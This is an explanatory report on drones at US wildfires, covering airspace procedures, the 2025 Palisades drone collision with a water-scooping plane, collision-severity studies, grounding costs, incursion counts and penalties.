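# Autonomous drones over wildfires: human exposure, collisions and loss of control

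## How aircraft and people work at a wildfire

A drone, or uncrewed aircraft, is an aircraft with nobody on board, flown either by a person over radio or by its own software. Fire agencies in the United States send drones over wildfires to map them, to find heat that people on the ground cannot see, and to light controlled burns. Developers are also testing larger drones that drop water. The argument for using drones is mainly about safety. Firefighting kills people, some of them in low-flying aircraft, and a drone's operator can do part of the same work from somewhere less dangerous. But many crewed aircraft already fly over wildfires, and each drone adds a collision risk for the people in them. Whether drones make firefighting safer overall depends a good deal on who is in the air, who is on the ground, and where they are.

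In the United States, most of the working rules come from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), through which federal, state, tribal and local fire agencies write common standards. Each agency decides whether to adopt them. Other countries have their own arrangements.

### From the first report to mop-up

A dispatch centre takes the first report of a fire and sends engines, crews and, if the fire looks serious enough, aircraft. Ideally, the first aircraft overhead carries the air tactical supervisor, who coordinates all aircraft working at the fire, usually from the air. *Standards for Aerial Supervision* (NWCG, 2024) puts the supervisor's plane in a right-hand circle 2,500 feet above the ground. From there the supervisor sizes up the fire, looks for power lines and other hazards, and gives each arriving aircraft a height to fly at. If no incident commander (the person in charge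 of the whole response) has arrived, the supervisor also works out with dispatch what the first crews should do.

Some of those crews also arrive by air. Smokejumpers parachute in, eight to twelve per plane, with supplies for 48 hours, and the plane then descends to 150 or 200 feet to drop their tools. Rappellers slide down ropes from a helicopter hovering at 250 feet or lower. Most firefighters drive as far as they can and walk the rest of the way. Their main job is to build fireline, a strip cleared of anything that burns. They use hand tools, chainsaws and bulldozers, often close to the flames.

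Airtankers are planes that drop retardant, a mix of water and fertiliser salts that changes how vegetation burns and keeps working after the water evaporates. A large airtanker carries 3,000 or 4,000 gallons, and a single-engine one carries about 800 at most. Pilots mostly lay retardant in lines beside or ahead of the fire to give crews more time. NWCG advises that drops should support people on the ground, and that retardant generally fails against flames longer than eight feet unless pilots lay it thick and wide. This limits how much a pilotless airtanker could improve safety, because the crews on the ground would still be exposed to the fire.

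In a typical drop, the pilot of a lead plane, a small aircraft that guides airtankers, first flies low over the target to look for hazards and people. The supervisor moves other aircraft out of the way and tells the ground crew to leave the strip, because a falling load can bring down branches and rocks. The lead plane then flies the intended line while the airtanker's crew watches (a "show-me" pass). If smoke or terrain hides the line, the lead plane also leads the drop run, flying about a quarter of a mile ahead of the airtanker and below 500 feet. The supervisor radios "clear to drop", and the airtanker releases its load at least 150 feet above the treetops. The minimum is 250 feet for the very largest aircraft and 60 feet for single-engine ones. Anyone on the radio, including a firefighter on the ground, can call off the run.

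Water scoopers are planes that refill by skimming a lake. Helicopters fill a hanging bucket or a tank from whatever water is nearby. NWCG estimates that a large helicopter on a three-minute round trip can deliver more than 45,000 gallons an hour, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 for a large airtanker that needs an hour to reload and return. So on a big fire near water, helicopters fly back and forth at the lowest altitudes for much of the day. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), an article for the U.S. Forest Service, describes the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, where the air tactical supervisor Jerry Serabia had nine helicopters working in the same place as a rotation of about ten airtankers.

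When the fire stops spreading, most of the aircraft leave and mop-up begins. Crews walk the burnt edge, feel for heat, and dig out and soak whatever still smoulders. The work is slow, often under fire-weakened trees, and involves a lot of exposure, meaning the number of people in a dangerous place multiplied by the time they spend there. A crew of twenty on mop-up for three days has far more exposure than two pilots making drops for an afternoon. But an hour of flying may be much more dangerous than an hour of mop-up, so exposure alone is not enough to decide which job a drone should take over first.

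### Who flies at what height

NWCG gives each kind of aircraft a standard height, which supervisors adjust for smoke and terrain. The speeds in the table are in knots. One knot is one nautical mile per hour, or 1.15 miles per hour.

| Aircraft | Standard height above ground | Typical cruising speed |
|---|---|---|
| Air tactical supervisor's plane | 2,500 feet | 150 knots or more |
| Large airtanker | 1,500 feet while waiting, 150 to 1,000 feet on a drop run | 235 to 450 knots, slower when dropping |
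| Water scooper | 1,500 feet while waiting, 150 to 1,000 feet on a drop run | 140 to 180 knots, slower when dropping |
| Lead plane | 150 to 1,000 feet | Matches the airtanker on a run |
| Helicopter | 0 to 500 feet | Under 130 knots |

Waiting aircraft stay in separate altitude layers, but an airtanker enters the helicopters' layer when it descends to drop. NWCG asks for at least 500 feet of vertical separation between aircraft in the same airspace, and preferably 1,000, which isn't possible under a 500-foot ceiling. The supervisor therefore separates them by place and time. Ridges and roads serve as boundaries that pilots must not cross without permission, and aircraft with the same target take turns.

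Small drones fly in this same layer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national aviation regulator, ordinarily keeps them below 400 feet. In most places this separates them from most other aircraft, but over a wildfire it puts them where helicopters and airtankers work. Pilots have little chance of spotting one. Avitt notes that unauthorised drones do not appear on a pilot's instruments and that aircraft make low runs at about 150 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 220 feet a second, so a pilot who sees a drone 600 feet ahead has less than three seconds before reaching it.

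Many crewed aircraft broadcast their positions by radio using ADS-B Out, and aircraft with ADS-B In can receive those broadcasts. In *Standards for Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations*, NWCG (2024) notes that the small drones fire agencies fly generally carry neither ADS-B nor a transponder that reports height to radar, and tells their pilots to give way to every crewed aircraft. The alternative, which a proposed federal rule addresses, is detect and avoid, in which sensors and software let a drone find other aircraft and keep clear of them.

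### The temporary flight restriction

A temporary flight restriction is an order by the aviation regulator that closes a block of airspace, such as that over a fire, to all but authorised aircraft. Its legal basis is section 91.137 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. FAA's *Chapter 20. Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)* gives three grounds for one: a hazard on the ground that low-flying aircraft would make worse, the safety of disaster relief aircraft, and the risk of sightseeing aircraft crowding the airspace. The second is the usual ground for wildfires. Fire managers request the restriction through dispatch, and one of the FAA's regional air traffic centres issues it.

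In *Standards for Airspace Coordination*, NWCG (2026) recommends that a flight restriction cover a circle at least seven nautical miles in radius, or about 200 square miles, and reach 4,500 feet above the highest ground in the fire area. Managers can ask for another size or shape, and NWCG tells them not to request a restriction automatically whenever aircraft go to a fire. Good reasons to request one include flying that is expected to last more than three hours, busy air routes nearby, or a fire likely to attract sightseers and hobby drones. Helicopters may therefore fly over a new fire for a while before any restriction is in place.

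"Closed" is also a slightly misleading word, because the regulation lets in five kinds of aircraft:

- aircraft that are taking part in the relief work under the direction of the official in charge
- aircraft carrying law enforcement officials
- aircraft on an instrument flight plan that air traffic control has approved
- aircraft flying directly to or from an airport inside the area, or unable to go round it because of weather or terrain, provided they give notice and do not get in the way
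- aircraft carrying accredited journalists, provided they file a flight plan and stay above the relief aircraft

The police exemption does not require calling anyone first. The journalists' exemption has a gap. NWCG reports that news aircraft have flown at any height while the relief aircraft were on the ground. The exemption does not cover news drones because no journalist is aboard, so their operators need separate FAA approval and must then agree a time and place with the official in charge.

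Hobbyists have no comparable way to get permission to enter the restricted airspace over a fire. When an unauthorised drone enters it, this is called an incursion, and the restriction does not physically prevent one. According to Avitt, once someone sights such a drone, the fire manager must halt all flights supporting the firefighting, including medical evacuations.

### The Fire Traffic Area

The Fire Traffic Area is the standard American arrangement of distances, altitudes and radio calls for aircraft working a fire. It is easy to confuse with the flight restriction. The Department of the Interior bulletin *IA IB 22-04* (2022) explains that the FAA controls the restriction, which keeps outsiders away, while the Fire Traffic Area is a procedure that firefighting aircraft follow among themselves. The *Fire Traffic Area (FTA) Safety Joint Bulletin* (2023) from CAL FIRE, California's state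 fire agency, traces the procedure's present form to a fatal mid-air collision over the Bus Fire in 2001. The procedure applies at every fire, even before any aircraft has arrived.

NWCG (2022) summarizes the scheme on a two-page card. An inbound pilot radios the supervisor at 12 nautical miles from the fire. The supervisor replies with the air pressure setting for the pilot's altimeter, the height at which the pilot may enter, the heights of the supervisor and the other aircraft, and any hazards. The pilot reads this back and enters. A pilot who gets no answer waits at least seven nautical miles from the fire. A jet airtanker cruising at 320 knots covers the five nautical miles between those two points in under a minute, so its pilot has little time to get an answer before having to hold.

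Aircraft measure their height by air pressure. If two pilots use different pressure settings, both can believe they are at their assigned heights, 500 feet apart, when they are actually closer.

Official descriptions differ on the area's size. CAL FIRE quotes a definition with a radius of five nautical miles, whereas NWCG's *Airspace Coordination* page gives 12. The radio calls come at the same distances under both, so the difference seems to matter little.

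Drones usually take off from inside the rings, so a call at 12 miles makes no sense for them. NWCG instead requires the drone's pilot to contact the supervisor before launch and to keep the drone on the ground until it is cleared. The National Interagency Fire Center's *UAS Info for Flight Crews* adds that every agency drone can hold an assigned altitude. The supervisor can therefore talk to an agency drone's pilot by radio and assign the drone an altitude, but can do neither with a hobbyist's drone. A drone with no person in charge of it would raise a different problem, because the procedure relies on people talking to each other. Somebody would still have to ask for the clearance and read it back.

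### What fire drones do, and how much the software decides

NWCG sorts fire drones into four types by size and endurance. The larger ones are mostly fixed-wing aircraft that contractors fly, some for up to 14 hours at a stretch, typically above all the other aircraft. They carry transponders and keep watch over the whole fire. The smaller ones typically weigh under 55 pounds, stay up for an hour at most, and work at or near the fireline. (These details come from the 2024 edition of the drone standards, which NWCG (2025) has since updated.)

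Mapping is the most routine job for a drone. It photographs the ground or traces the fire's edge, and its crew turns the result into a map for the people planning the next day's work. With an infrared camera, it can also find hot spots hidden by smoke or ash, which may shorten the search during mop-up. Drones replace people most directly in aerial ignition. Crews often burn off the vegetation between a fireline and an advancing fire so that the fire has nothing left to burn when it arrives. They have traditionally done this on foot with torches or from a helicopter flying low and slowly, but a drone can drop small incendiary spheres instead.

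NIFC does not list dropping water or foam among the services that agency and contractor drones provide. Weight is one obstacle, since seven gallons of water weigh more than an entire 55-pound drone. Developers have tried two ways around this: a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and teams of drones that reach a fire while it is still small.

People use "autonomous" for different arrangements. A person steers a remotely piloted drone or directs its flight part by part, as when a firefighter flies a small camera drone along a ridge to look for hot spots. Under supervised autonomy, software flies the drone and carries out the task while a person watches and can intervene. A simple example is a mapping drone that follows a grid of parallel lines over a burnt area, with its pilot ready to take over. With a fully autonomous drone, software decides and flies the whole mission without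 needing a person to approve each step. At a wildfire, such a drone would take off on a smoke alarm, pick its target and drop its load before anybody had looked at the fire.

An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with a pilot at the controls, with a pilot only watching, or with nobody on board. The Black Hawk helicopter in the California tests is one example. The term describes who may be on board, not how much the software decides.

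In the United States, remote pilots routinely fly the drones used at wildfires, with stretches of supervised autonomous flight for jobs like mapping. NWCG's *Incident Position Description* for drone crews assumes a remote pilot, a visual observer and clearance before takeoff. Flying a drone beyond the operator's unaided sight (beyond visual line of sight) requires a special FAA waiver, even inside a flight restriction.

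The one exception is a lost link, a break in the radio connection between a drone and its operator. Under NIFC's *Interagency Aviation Mishap Response Plan Insert*, approved drones respond to a lost link by returning to their launch site. During the return, an ordinary remotely piloted drone flies on software alone, and its operator cannot correct it. If the drone does not make the programmed return, NIFC calls the event a flyaway, and the crew must warn everybody nearby, clear the airspace and suspend flying in the area.

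### The trade-off

For any job that a drone might take over, the comparison has this form:

*net harm avoided = (exposure removed × harm per hour of exposure) − (collision harm + grounding harm + lost-control harm)*

Exposure removed is the number of person-hours that people no longer spend in a dangerous place, minus any new hours that the drone's crew spends there. If a drone pilot has to stand beside the fireline, some of the risk shifts to the pilot. Harm per hour of exposure is the expected number of deaths and serious injuries per person-hour of a given job, so it differs between a cockpit crew and a mop-up crew.

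Collision harm is the chance that a drone hits a crewed aircraft, multiplied by the deaths and injuries to expect if it does. Grounding harm is what the fire does to people while aircraft wait, and it needs no collision, only a sighting. Lost-control harm covers drones that crash, fly away or act on a mistaken decision and hurt someone. (A flyaway that strikes a helicopter belongs under collisions, or it would count twice.)

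Each term has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. If a drone maps a fire at an hour when no crewed aircraft would have flown, it does not reduce any pilot's exposure, though its map may still keep a crew out of danger the next morning. Incursions add to the harm that drones in general do at wildfires, but they count for little against a fire agency's own drone programme, because ending that programme would not stop any hobbyist from flying.

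More autonomy could let one operator stand further from the fire or look after several drones, which would further reduce human exposure. It could also put more drones into the lowest few hundred feet above the ground, with fewer people able to stop one.

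## The Palisades Fire collision and the grounding of firefighting aircraft

### The collision on 9 January 2025

Two days into the Palisades Fire on the western edge of Los Angeles, a small camera drone hit one of the planes fighting it. The government of Quebec had supplied the plane, a twin-engine Canadair CL-415 water scooper, or Super Scooper, that carries a crew of two. Peter Akemann, a co-founder of a video game company, was flying the drone.

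According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, Akemann launched the drone from the top floor of a parking structure in Santa Monica and flew it toward Pacific Palisades to look at the fire damage. He flew it at least 2,500 metres (about 1.5 miles) and lost sight of it. The drone hit the Super Scooper's left wing and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches. An FAA flight restriction prohibited drones near the fire at the time.

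The drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, according to Epstein's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed into L.A. Fire Bomber in January Sentenced* (2025) and PetaPixel's *Man Who Crashed Drone into Firefighting Airplane Gets Jailtime* (2025). The prosecutors' announcement does not name the model. The Mini 3 Pro is a folding quadcopter that weighs 249 grams, or just over half a pound, with its standard battery.

Akemann piloted the drone remotely, though perhaps not for the whole flight. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025), he wrote to the court that he lost the signal and then lost contact with the drone. The collision may have caused the signal loss, or the drone may already have been out of his control when the plane hit it. Prosecutors treated him as flying it at the moment of impact.

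The plane's crew apparently did not notice the collision. *Drone strike sharpens focus on ‘effective’ airspace management*, published by Revolution.Aero, reports that they kept scooping water from Santa Monica Bay and dropping it on the fire, and that maintenance staff found the hole after the plane landed at Van Nuys Airport. For CNN, Muntean, McCleary and Legge relayed a report that the collision temporarily grounded all aircraft at the Palisades Fire. If both accounts are right, either the aircraft were grounded after the plane landed or someone other than the crew had seen the drone.

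Much about the impact remains unclear because no safety investigator has published an account of it. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Canadair CL-415 C-GQBE, Thursday 9 January 2025* (2025) gives the time as 14:38 and notes that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, left the matter to the FBI. The board determined no probable cause and planned no report. Knowing the drone's height, the plane's speed and which part of the drone went through the wing would help prevent another collision, but these details matter much less to a criminal case than who flew the drone and whether the flight was reckless.

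Accounts differ slightly on how long the plane was out of service. Epstein, who also mentions internal structural damage, says at least three days. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) gives four days. Carey, in *Photos Reveal Damage To CL-415 From Drone Strike*, reported that the plane was due back on Tuesday, 14 January. The collision happened on a Thursday afternoon, so on that schedule firefighters lost the plane for four full days and parts of two others. According to PetaPixel, it was one of only two Super Scoopers available.

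In September 2025, Judge Michael Fitzgerald sentenced Akemann to 14 days in federal prison and 30 days of home detention. Under the plea agreement, Akemann also accepted 150 hours of community service. According to Courthouse News, the judge added a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, which covered the repairs and the rent that Los Angeles County had paid Quebec for the grounded plane. Prosecutors had earlier put the repairs at $65,169 or more. That leaves up to about $82,000 for rent, which may therefore have cost more than the repairs.

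The collision closely resembles one in September 2017, when a hobby drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near New York. According to Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Black Hawk/Drone Collision*, the operator was two and a half miles away, had deliberately flown the drone out of sight, and did not know that a flight restriction covered the area. The NTSB attributed the 2017 collision to the operator's failure to see and avoid the helicopter. Akemann likewise had no reliable way to notice an approaching plane once he lost sight of his drone.

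### The police helicopter at Encino

On 7 July 2026, a drone hit a Los Angeles police helicopter near a brush fire in Encino, in the San Fernando Valley. Police had sent the helicopter to the fire, and its pilot made an emergency landing at Van Nuys after the strike. Nobody was hurt. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD helicopter makes emergency landing after being hit by drone* (2026) puts the fire at eight acres, with 153 firefighters working on it and water-dropping helicopters overhead. A fallen power line had apparently started it around midday.

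The drone damaged the helicopter's windshield, according to a preliminary FAA report cited in KABC's *FBI, FAA Now Investigating Drone Collision with LAPD Helicopter in Tarzana* (2026). Police1's *Drone crashes into LAPD helicopter as first responders fight brush fire* (2026) calls the damage minor. KABC reports that the drone measured roughly three feet by three feet, so it probably weighed several kilograms. A police official believed the operator might have been trying to film the fire. Three days after the collision, federal investigators were still looking for the operator, so it remained unknown how the drone was flying and how much of the flying its software did.

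The drone hit the helicopter in Tarzana, the next neighbourhood to the west. A fire this small may not have had a flight restriction, though drone operators in the United States must give way to crewed aircraft even without one. Closing the airspace over large fires would do little to prevent a collision like this one, because the danger begins when the first helicopter arrives and people nearby want to see what is burning.

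The Super Scooper's crew kept working with a hole in the wing, while the police pilot evidently knew something was wrong and landed. Even slight damage to a windshield is more worrying than a hole of the same size in a wing, because a drone that comes through the windshield can hit the pilot.

### Impact energy

The usual starting point for judging how bad a collision could be is kinetic energy:

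*E = ½mv²*

Here *m* is the drone's mass in kilograms, *v* is the speed in metres per second at which the drone and aircraft meet, and *E* is the energy in joules. Avitt gives 150 miles per hour (67 metres per second) as a typical speed for a low run over a fire. At that speed, the energy for a 0.25-kilogram drone, about the mass of Akemann's, is ½ × 0.25 × 67², or about 560 joules, the same as that of a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly six metres.

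| Drone | Mass | Energy at 150 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Small folding camera drone | 0.25 kg | 560 joules |
| Older hobby quadcopter (2.7 lb) | 1.2 kg | 2,700 joules |
| Upper limit for a "small" drone in the US (55 lb) | 25 kg | 56,000 joules |
| Large cargo or water-dropping drone | 100 kg | 224,000 joules |

The 100-kilogram drone has 400 times the energy of the smallest one, roughly that of a family car at nearly 40 miles per hour. Energy is proportional to mass and to the square of the speed at which the drone and plane meet, so the direction of flight matters too. If the 0.25-kilogram drone is flying at 20 metres per second straight toward the plane, they meet at 87 metres per second and the energy is about 950 joules. If it is flying at that speed in the same direction as the plane, they meet at 47 metres per second and the energy is under 300 joules.

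QinetiQ's *Guidance on the design of drones* (2023), written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), identifies impact energy as the dominant factor in how dangerous a collision with a consumer drone is, but it also lists design features that matter. The same energy does more damage when it arrives through a small, hard part such as a motor. A fixed-wing drone with its propeller at the front is more dangerous than one with the propeller behind, because the motor hits first and at full closing speed. Arms that fold or snap on impact reduce the damage, as do tough bumpers around the motors. A fire agency choosing between two drones of equal weight could take these features into account.

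### What the impact tests found

Aircraft makers' decades of data on bird strikes may not predict the damage from a drone of the same weight. Researchers at the University of Dayton Research Institute fired a DJI Phantom 2, a 2.1-pound quadcopter, at 238 miles per hour into a wing from a Mooney M20, a light aircraft. *Risk in the Sky?* (Gregg, 2018) reports that the drone tore open the leading edge, bored into the wing and damaged the main spar, the beam that carries most of the wing's load. The researchers then fired a gel "bird" of about the same weight at another part of the wing. It did more visible damage to the leading edge but did not damage the spar.

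The test consisted of one shot of each kind, at 238 miles per hour, which is faster than a Super Scooper cruises, and the aircraft slows down further to drop. The impact energy was about 5,400 joules, nearly ten times the figure for Akemann's drone at 150 miles per hour. The test therefore does not show that a small camera drone would have broken the Super Scooper's spar. It does suggest that bird-strike data understate the danger from drones, as does a much larger EASA project. *Vulnerability of manned aircraft to drone strikes*, EASA's slides on the project, summarises about 1,500 simulated collisions. A bird's body flows around the structure it hits, whereas a drone's force is concentrated where its components are, and its peak forces are higher.

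EASA also found that drones under 250 grams pose no hazard to large aircraft and business jets. "Hazard" here means damage that threatens the safety of the flight, which a hole in the skin may not do. The Palisades collision roughly fits this finding, since a drone weighing almost exactly 250 grams went into the wing and the crew flew on unaware. However, EASA notes that it simulated only traditional aluminium airframes and perfectly frontal collisions, and that its probabilities for helicopters covered only hits on the fuselage.

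Helicopters did considerably worse in the tests. The *Small remotely piloted aircraft systems (drones) mid-air collision study*, by Britain's Department for Transport, Military Aviation Authority and British Airline Pilots' Association, combined laboratory impacts with computer modelling. Jackman (2017), in *Collision Course*, reports that windscreens without bird-strike certification had very limited resistance to drones, and that helicopter tail rotors were also very vulnerable. In an American study of airliners and business jets from the same year, windscreens generally suffered the least damage and horizontal stabilisers (the small wings at the tail) the most, according to Controller's *Impacts Of Airborne Drone-Manned Aircraft Collisions Detailed In Study For FAA* (2018). The windscreen results probably differ because jet windscreens are built to withstand birds and those of many light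 helicopters are not.

The most detailed study of drone collisions with helicopters, done for the FAA, is *Determine the Collision Severity of small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* by Olivares, De Abreu, Castillo and colleagues (2024). They took apart and scanned a four-seat Robinson R44, tested samples of its materials and built a computer model of it. They then simulated 135 collisions with eight drones weighing between 2.7 and 55 pounds. The drone always flew at 39 knots, while the helicopter hovered or flew at 55 or 110 knots. The R44 is lighter than most helicopters that drop water on fires, but it shares a certification class with 94% of American helicopters, including many of the smaller ones that fire and police agencies use.

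They graded the damage from level 1, which is negligible, to level 4. Level 2 means lasting dents, and level 3 means the skin breaks or part of the drone gets inside. At level 4, the drone penetrates and the main structure fails, or a rotor blade loses material or twists so much that it goes out of balance. The hole in the Super Scooper was probably level 3, so a large plane can take a level 3 hit without its crew feeling it.

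The results depended heavily on where the drone hit:

- **Windshield.** Every drone, down to the 2.7-pound quadcopter, caused level 4 damage whenever the helicopter was moving forward. Three of the heavier ones did so even when it was hovering.
- **Main rotor.** The 2.7-pound quadcopter dented the blade, a level 2. The drones of 25 and 55 pounds caused level 4 damage at every speed, because the blade's own rotation supplies most of the impact speed even in a hover.
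- **Tail rotor.** Any hit would probably make the blade's skin come unstuck, with loss of control to follow. The foam wing of a four-pound drone was enough.
- **Nose.** At hovering speed, every drone bounced off with little damage. At the highest speed, the 25- and 55-pound drones wrecked the front of the fuselage.

One rotor result shows why energy and visible damage aren't enough to judge a collision's severity. A 25-pound fixed-wing drone did only moderate structural damage to the main blade, which alone would have been graded level 2. But it also bent and twisted the blade so far that the helicopter would have lost control, so the researchers graded the collision level 4.

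Olivares and colleagues conclude that impacts with drones under 10 pounds are less severe, even at higher speeds. This seems fair for the rotor and the nose, but by their own results it does not hold for the windshield, where the Encino drone hit.

Most real collisions will probably be milder than these. The researchers lined up each drone to strike squarely, often with its motors or centre of gravity aimed at the target, and they expect most actual collisions to be less direct. The damage at Encino, where a fairly large drone struck a windshield and hurt nobody, also suggests a glancing or slow impact. In 2017, a plane approaching a Quebec airport hit a drone at 1,500 feet and was left with scratches and a smear of paint, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A17Q0162* (2018). Olivares and colleagues also tested whether helicopter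 downwash, the air that the rotor pushes down, would make a collision milder by deflecting the lightest quadcopter, but the deflected hits were just as severe as the direct ones.

However, real collisions have confirmed the worst finding. Olivares and colleagues cite a January 2021 crash in Chile in which a drone weighing about 1.26 pounds pierced the windshield of a military helicopter and injured the pilot. That drone weighed less than half as much as the lightest one in their simulations, but more than twice as much as Akemann's. They also cite a 2023 collision at Daytona Beach in which a two-pound drone hit the rotor blade of an R44 helicopter and did $60,000 of damage. The dent matched their simulation well.

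The same drone could therefore scratch an aircraft, make a hole that nobody notices for hours, or injure a pilot. In a statement to the court, the general manager of Quebec's air service wrote that a strike on the engines or cockpit windshield could have caused a fatal crash. It is uncertain whether a 250-gram drone could do this by hitting a Super Scooper's windshield. The danger is more plausible for a light helicopter with an ordinary windshield.

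### Why one drone stops every aircraft

The air tactical supervisor keeps aircraft apart by radio, but can't radio someone flying a drone from a rooftop in Santa Monica, and doesn't know how high the drone is or where it will go next. Twenty aircraft may therefore have to land or leave because of a half-pound drone, even though the closed airspace covers 200 square miles.

Pilots cannot rely on watching for drones. Small drones typically do not show up on radar, according to Revolution.Aero. Dave Mundwiler, a lead plane pilot whom Avitt interviewed, compares them to birds that flash in front of a car. Lyndsay Johnson, an assistant director of aviation safety at the Forest Service, has heard of misses so close that pilots could count the propellers.

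Moving everyone to the other side of the fire also helps only briefly, because a drone flying at 20 metres per second can be six kilometres from where it was last seen within five minutes. Flying can resume once the drone is "confirmed to be clear of the area", according to Brian Fennessy, director of the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, in the Interior Department's *No Drone Zone Near Wildfires* (2026). This is hard to confirm because a helicopter crew that can't see the drone can't tell whether it has landed or is hidden behind smoke.

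It is less clear than the rule implies that a halt is always the right decision. The tests above estimate how bad a collision would be, but not how likely one is on a given run with a drone nearby, which both Olivares and colleagues and QinetiQ list as work still to be done. Fire managers therefore have to weigh a measurable delay against an unknown chance of death. Mundwiler regards flying on as "a losing compromise", and for an ordinary water drop this seems reasonable, since the crew's lives are at stake and another drop can follow in a few minutes. The case for halting is weakest for medical evacuation flights, where the delay itself may kill someone.

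### What a pause costs

Close encounters with drones can ground firefighting aircraft for up to 15 minutes, according to Avitt, but some groundings last longer. A drone grounded aircraft at Spokane, Washington, for about 30 minutes on 3 August 2026, the drone news site DroneXL (2026) reported. In New Mexico that month, drones grounded airtankers and helicopters twice in one week over the Frijoles Fire.

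At NWCG's delivery rates, a 15-minute halt reduces delivery by over 11,000 gallons for a single large helicopter on a three-minute round trip, and by an average of 500 to 750 gallons for a large airtanker on an hourly cycle. Halts mainly affect helicopters working close to water, which are also the aircraft most at risk from a drone.

If the Super Scooper would have flown ten hours a day, its four days on the ground after the collision meant about 40 lost hours of flying. Stopping the nine helicopters and roughly ten airtankers at the Palisades Fire for 15 minutes would lose nearly five aircraft-hours, so eight or nine such halts would lose as much flying time as the collision did. The estimate for halts is on the high side, because airtankers in a rotation spend part of their time reloading anyway. But the two Los Angeles fires had 184 reported incursions between them, and even if only a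 small fraction of those stopped the aircraft, halts probably took away more flying time than the collision did. In the trade-off set out earlier, grounding harm deserves at least as much attention as collision harm.

Hours and gallons are still a poor measure of harm to people. A pause may do no harm while crews mop up a quiet edge, but it could be very serious when a new fire is running toward houses or a crew is relying on drops to keep its escape route open. It is nearly impossible to know how many homes or acres burned because of a particular pause, since nobody can observe how the same fire would have spread with the aircraft flying.

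### How many incursions there are

Published counts differ widely, mainly because they cover different agencies, places and periods.

| Who counted | Where and when | Incursions |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Service | National, 2025 | 218 |
| Forest Service | Eaton and Palisades fires only (part of the 218) | 184 |
| Forest Service | National, the previous seven years together | 125 |
| Interior Department | Its own records, 2025 | 53 |
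| Interior Department | Its own records, 2026 up to May | 4 |
| Forest Service, as reported by DroneXL | National, 2026 up to late August | 67 |
| Spokane County sheriff | Spokane fires, 2 August 2026 | 26 |

The Forest Service, which counted 218 incursions, is part of the Department of Agriculture, and its count is separate from the Interior Department's 53. Adding the two could count the same drone twice. Outside the two Los Angeles fires, the Forest Service counted only 34 incursions in 2025, fewer than the Interior Department's 53. So the Interior Department must have counted some of the Los Angeles incursions, or the Forest Service's total leaves out some of the Interior Department's, or both. Depending on the overlap, the two agencies together recorded between 218 and 271 incursions.

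Of the 53 reported drone incursions in the Interior Department's count, 44 threatened or directly interfered with firefighting aircraft.

Two fires beside Los Angeles, a city of nearly four million people, account for 84% of the drone reports in the Forest Service's record year, 2025, so the jump from 125 reports in seven years to 218 in one exaggerates how quickly the problem is growing nationally. Without those two fires, reports still rose from an earlier average of about 18 a year to 34 in 2025, and they had reached 67 in 2026 with some of the fire season left. However, the 2026 season was severe, and Oregon had its worst on record. More fires and more aircraft mean more chances for somebody to report a drone, and people may also have reported drones more readily after the Palisades collision.

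*Civilian drones ground aircraft battling Wash. wildfires* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that four of the 26 drones at Spokane crossed directly into the path of firefighting aircraft. If the Forest Service's national total of 67 includes all 26, a single day at one group of fires accounts for nearly two-fifths of it. If the total leaves them out because a county sheriff recorded them, it is too low.

All of these figures probably miss many drones. Johnson, at the Forest Service, suspects that the true number is higher, because detection depends on visibility and on having the right equipment. The Super Scooper's crew did not see the drone that hit their plane, and might never have known it was there had it passed a few feet to one side. During the Los Angeles fires, a team with drone-detection equipment made 49 detections and intercepts in one day, while the entire country had recorded 125 incursions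 over the previous seven years. Better detection may explain part of the Los Angeles total, and fires without such equipment may have far more drones over them than anyone records.

Counts can also be too high, because several people can report the same drone. A pilot with only a second to look can mistake a bird for a drone, or a drone for a bird. Olivares and colleagues describe a light helicopter in Los Angeles whose windscreen was hit at about 70 knots. The FAA's database lists it as a bird strike, but the pilot suggested that there was no evidence of a bird. These errors make the counts less accurate, but they seem unlikely to outweigh the number of drones that nobody sees.

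### Penalties and counter-drone teams

Flying a drone in restricted airspace around a wildfire is a federal crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison. Avitt gives the maximum civil penalty as $20,000. Oregon's emergency management department warned drone operators in August 2026 of fines of up to $75,000, according to DroneXL. The two figures appear to come from different federal provisions. Operators can also lose their equipment and their pilot certificates.

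Akemann's prison term was near the lower end of the range, but he had to pay well above these figures, mainly because of the restitution. His lawyer asked for no prison time and prosecutors asked for 30 days. Judge Fitzgerald chose two weeks because he thought deterring others required some time in custody. Akemann's lawyer said Akemann had assumed the drone had run out of power or hit a tree. The prosecutor answered that Akemann had admitted owning the drone only after the FBI searched his home.

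It isn't clear how much a sentence like this deters people. Avitt sorts those who fly drones over fires into the criminal, the careless and the clueless. A prison term might discourage a careless operator who has heard of it, but it can't discourage someone who doesn't know that a restriction exists, as the New York operator in 2017 did not. Incursions outside Los Angeles went up in the year after the sentencing, but the fire season was also worse, so the counts can't show whether the sentence deterred anyone.

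Counter-drone teams respond to drone flights in progress. After the Palisades collision, the FBI formed one with the Los Angeles County fire and sheriff's departments. Its equipment detects a drone when someone switches it on and tracks both the drone and its operator, whom officers then go and find. In Spokane, the sheriff's office identified several operators within days and referred citations to the FAA. Detection may also shorten the pauses in firefighting flights if the team can tell the supervisor that a drone has landed, so the supervisor doesn't have to guess. Getting the equipment to a fire quickly is difficult. At an eight-acre fire like the one in Encino, the aircraft may have finished their work before a team could arrive.

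The House of Representatives passed the Wildfire Aerial Response Safety Act in March 2026, and the bill was still pending in the Senate in late August. It would require the FAA to study drone incursions.

### From hobby drones to authorised ones

Both Los Angeles strikes and all the incursion counts involve drones that had no clearance to fly among the firefighting aircraft. The counts therefore cannot give a collision rate for an agency's own drones, whether a person or software flies them. Calculating that rate would require records of how many hours authorised drones fly near crewed aircraft and how often something goes wrong.

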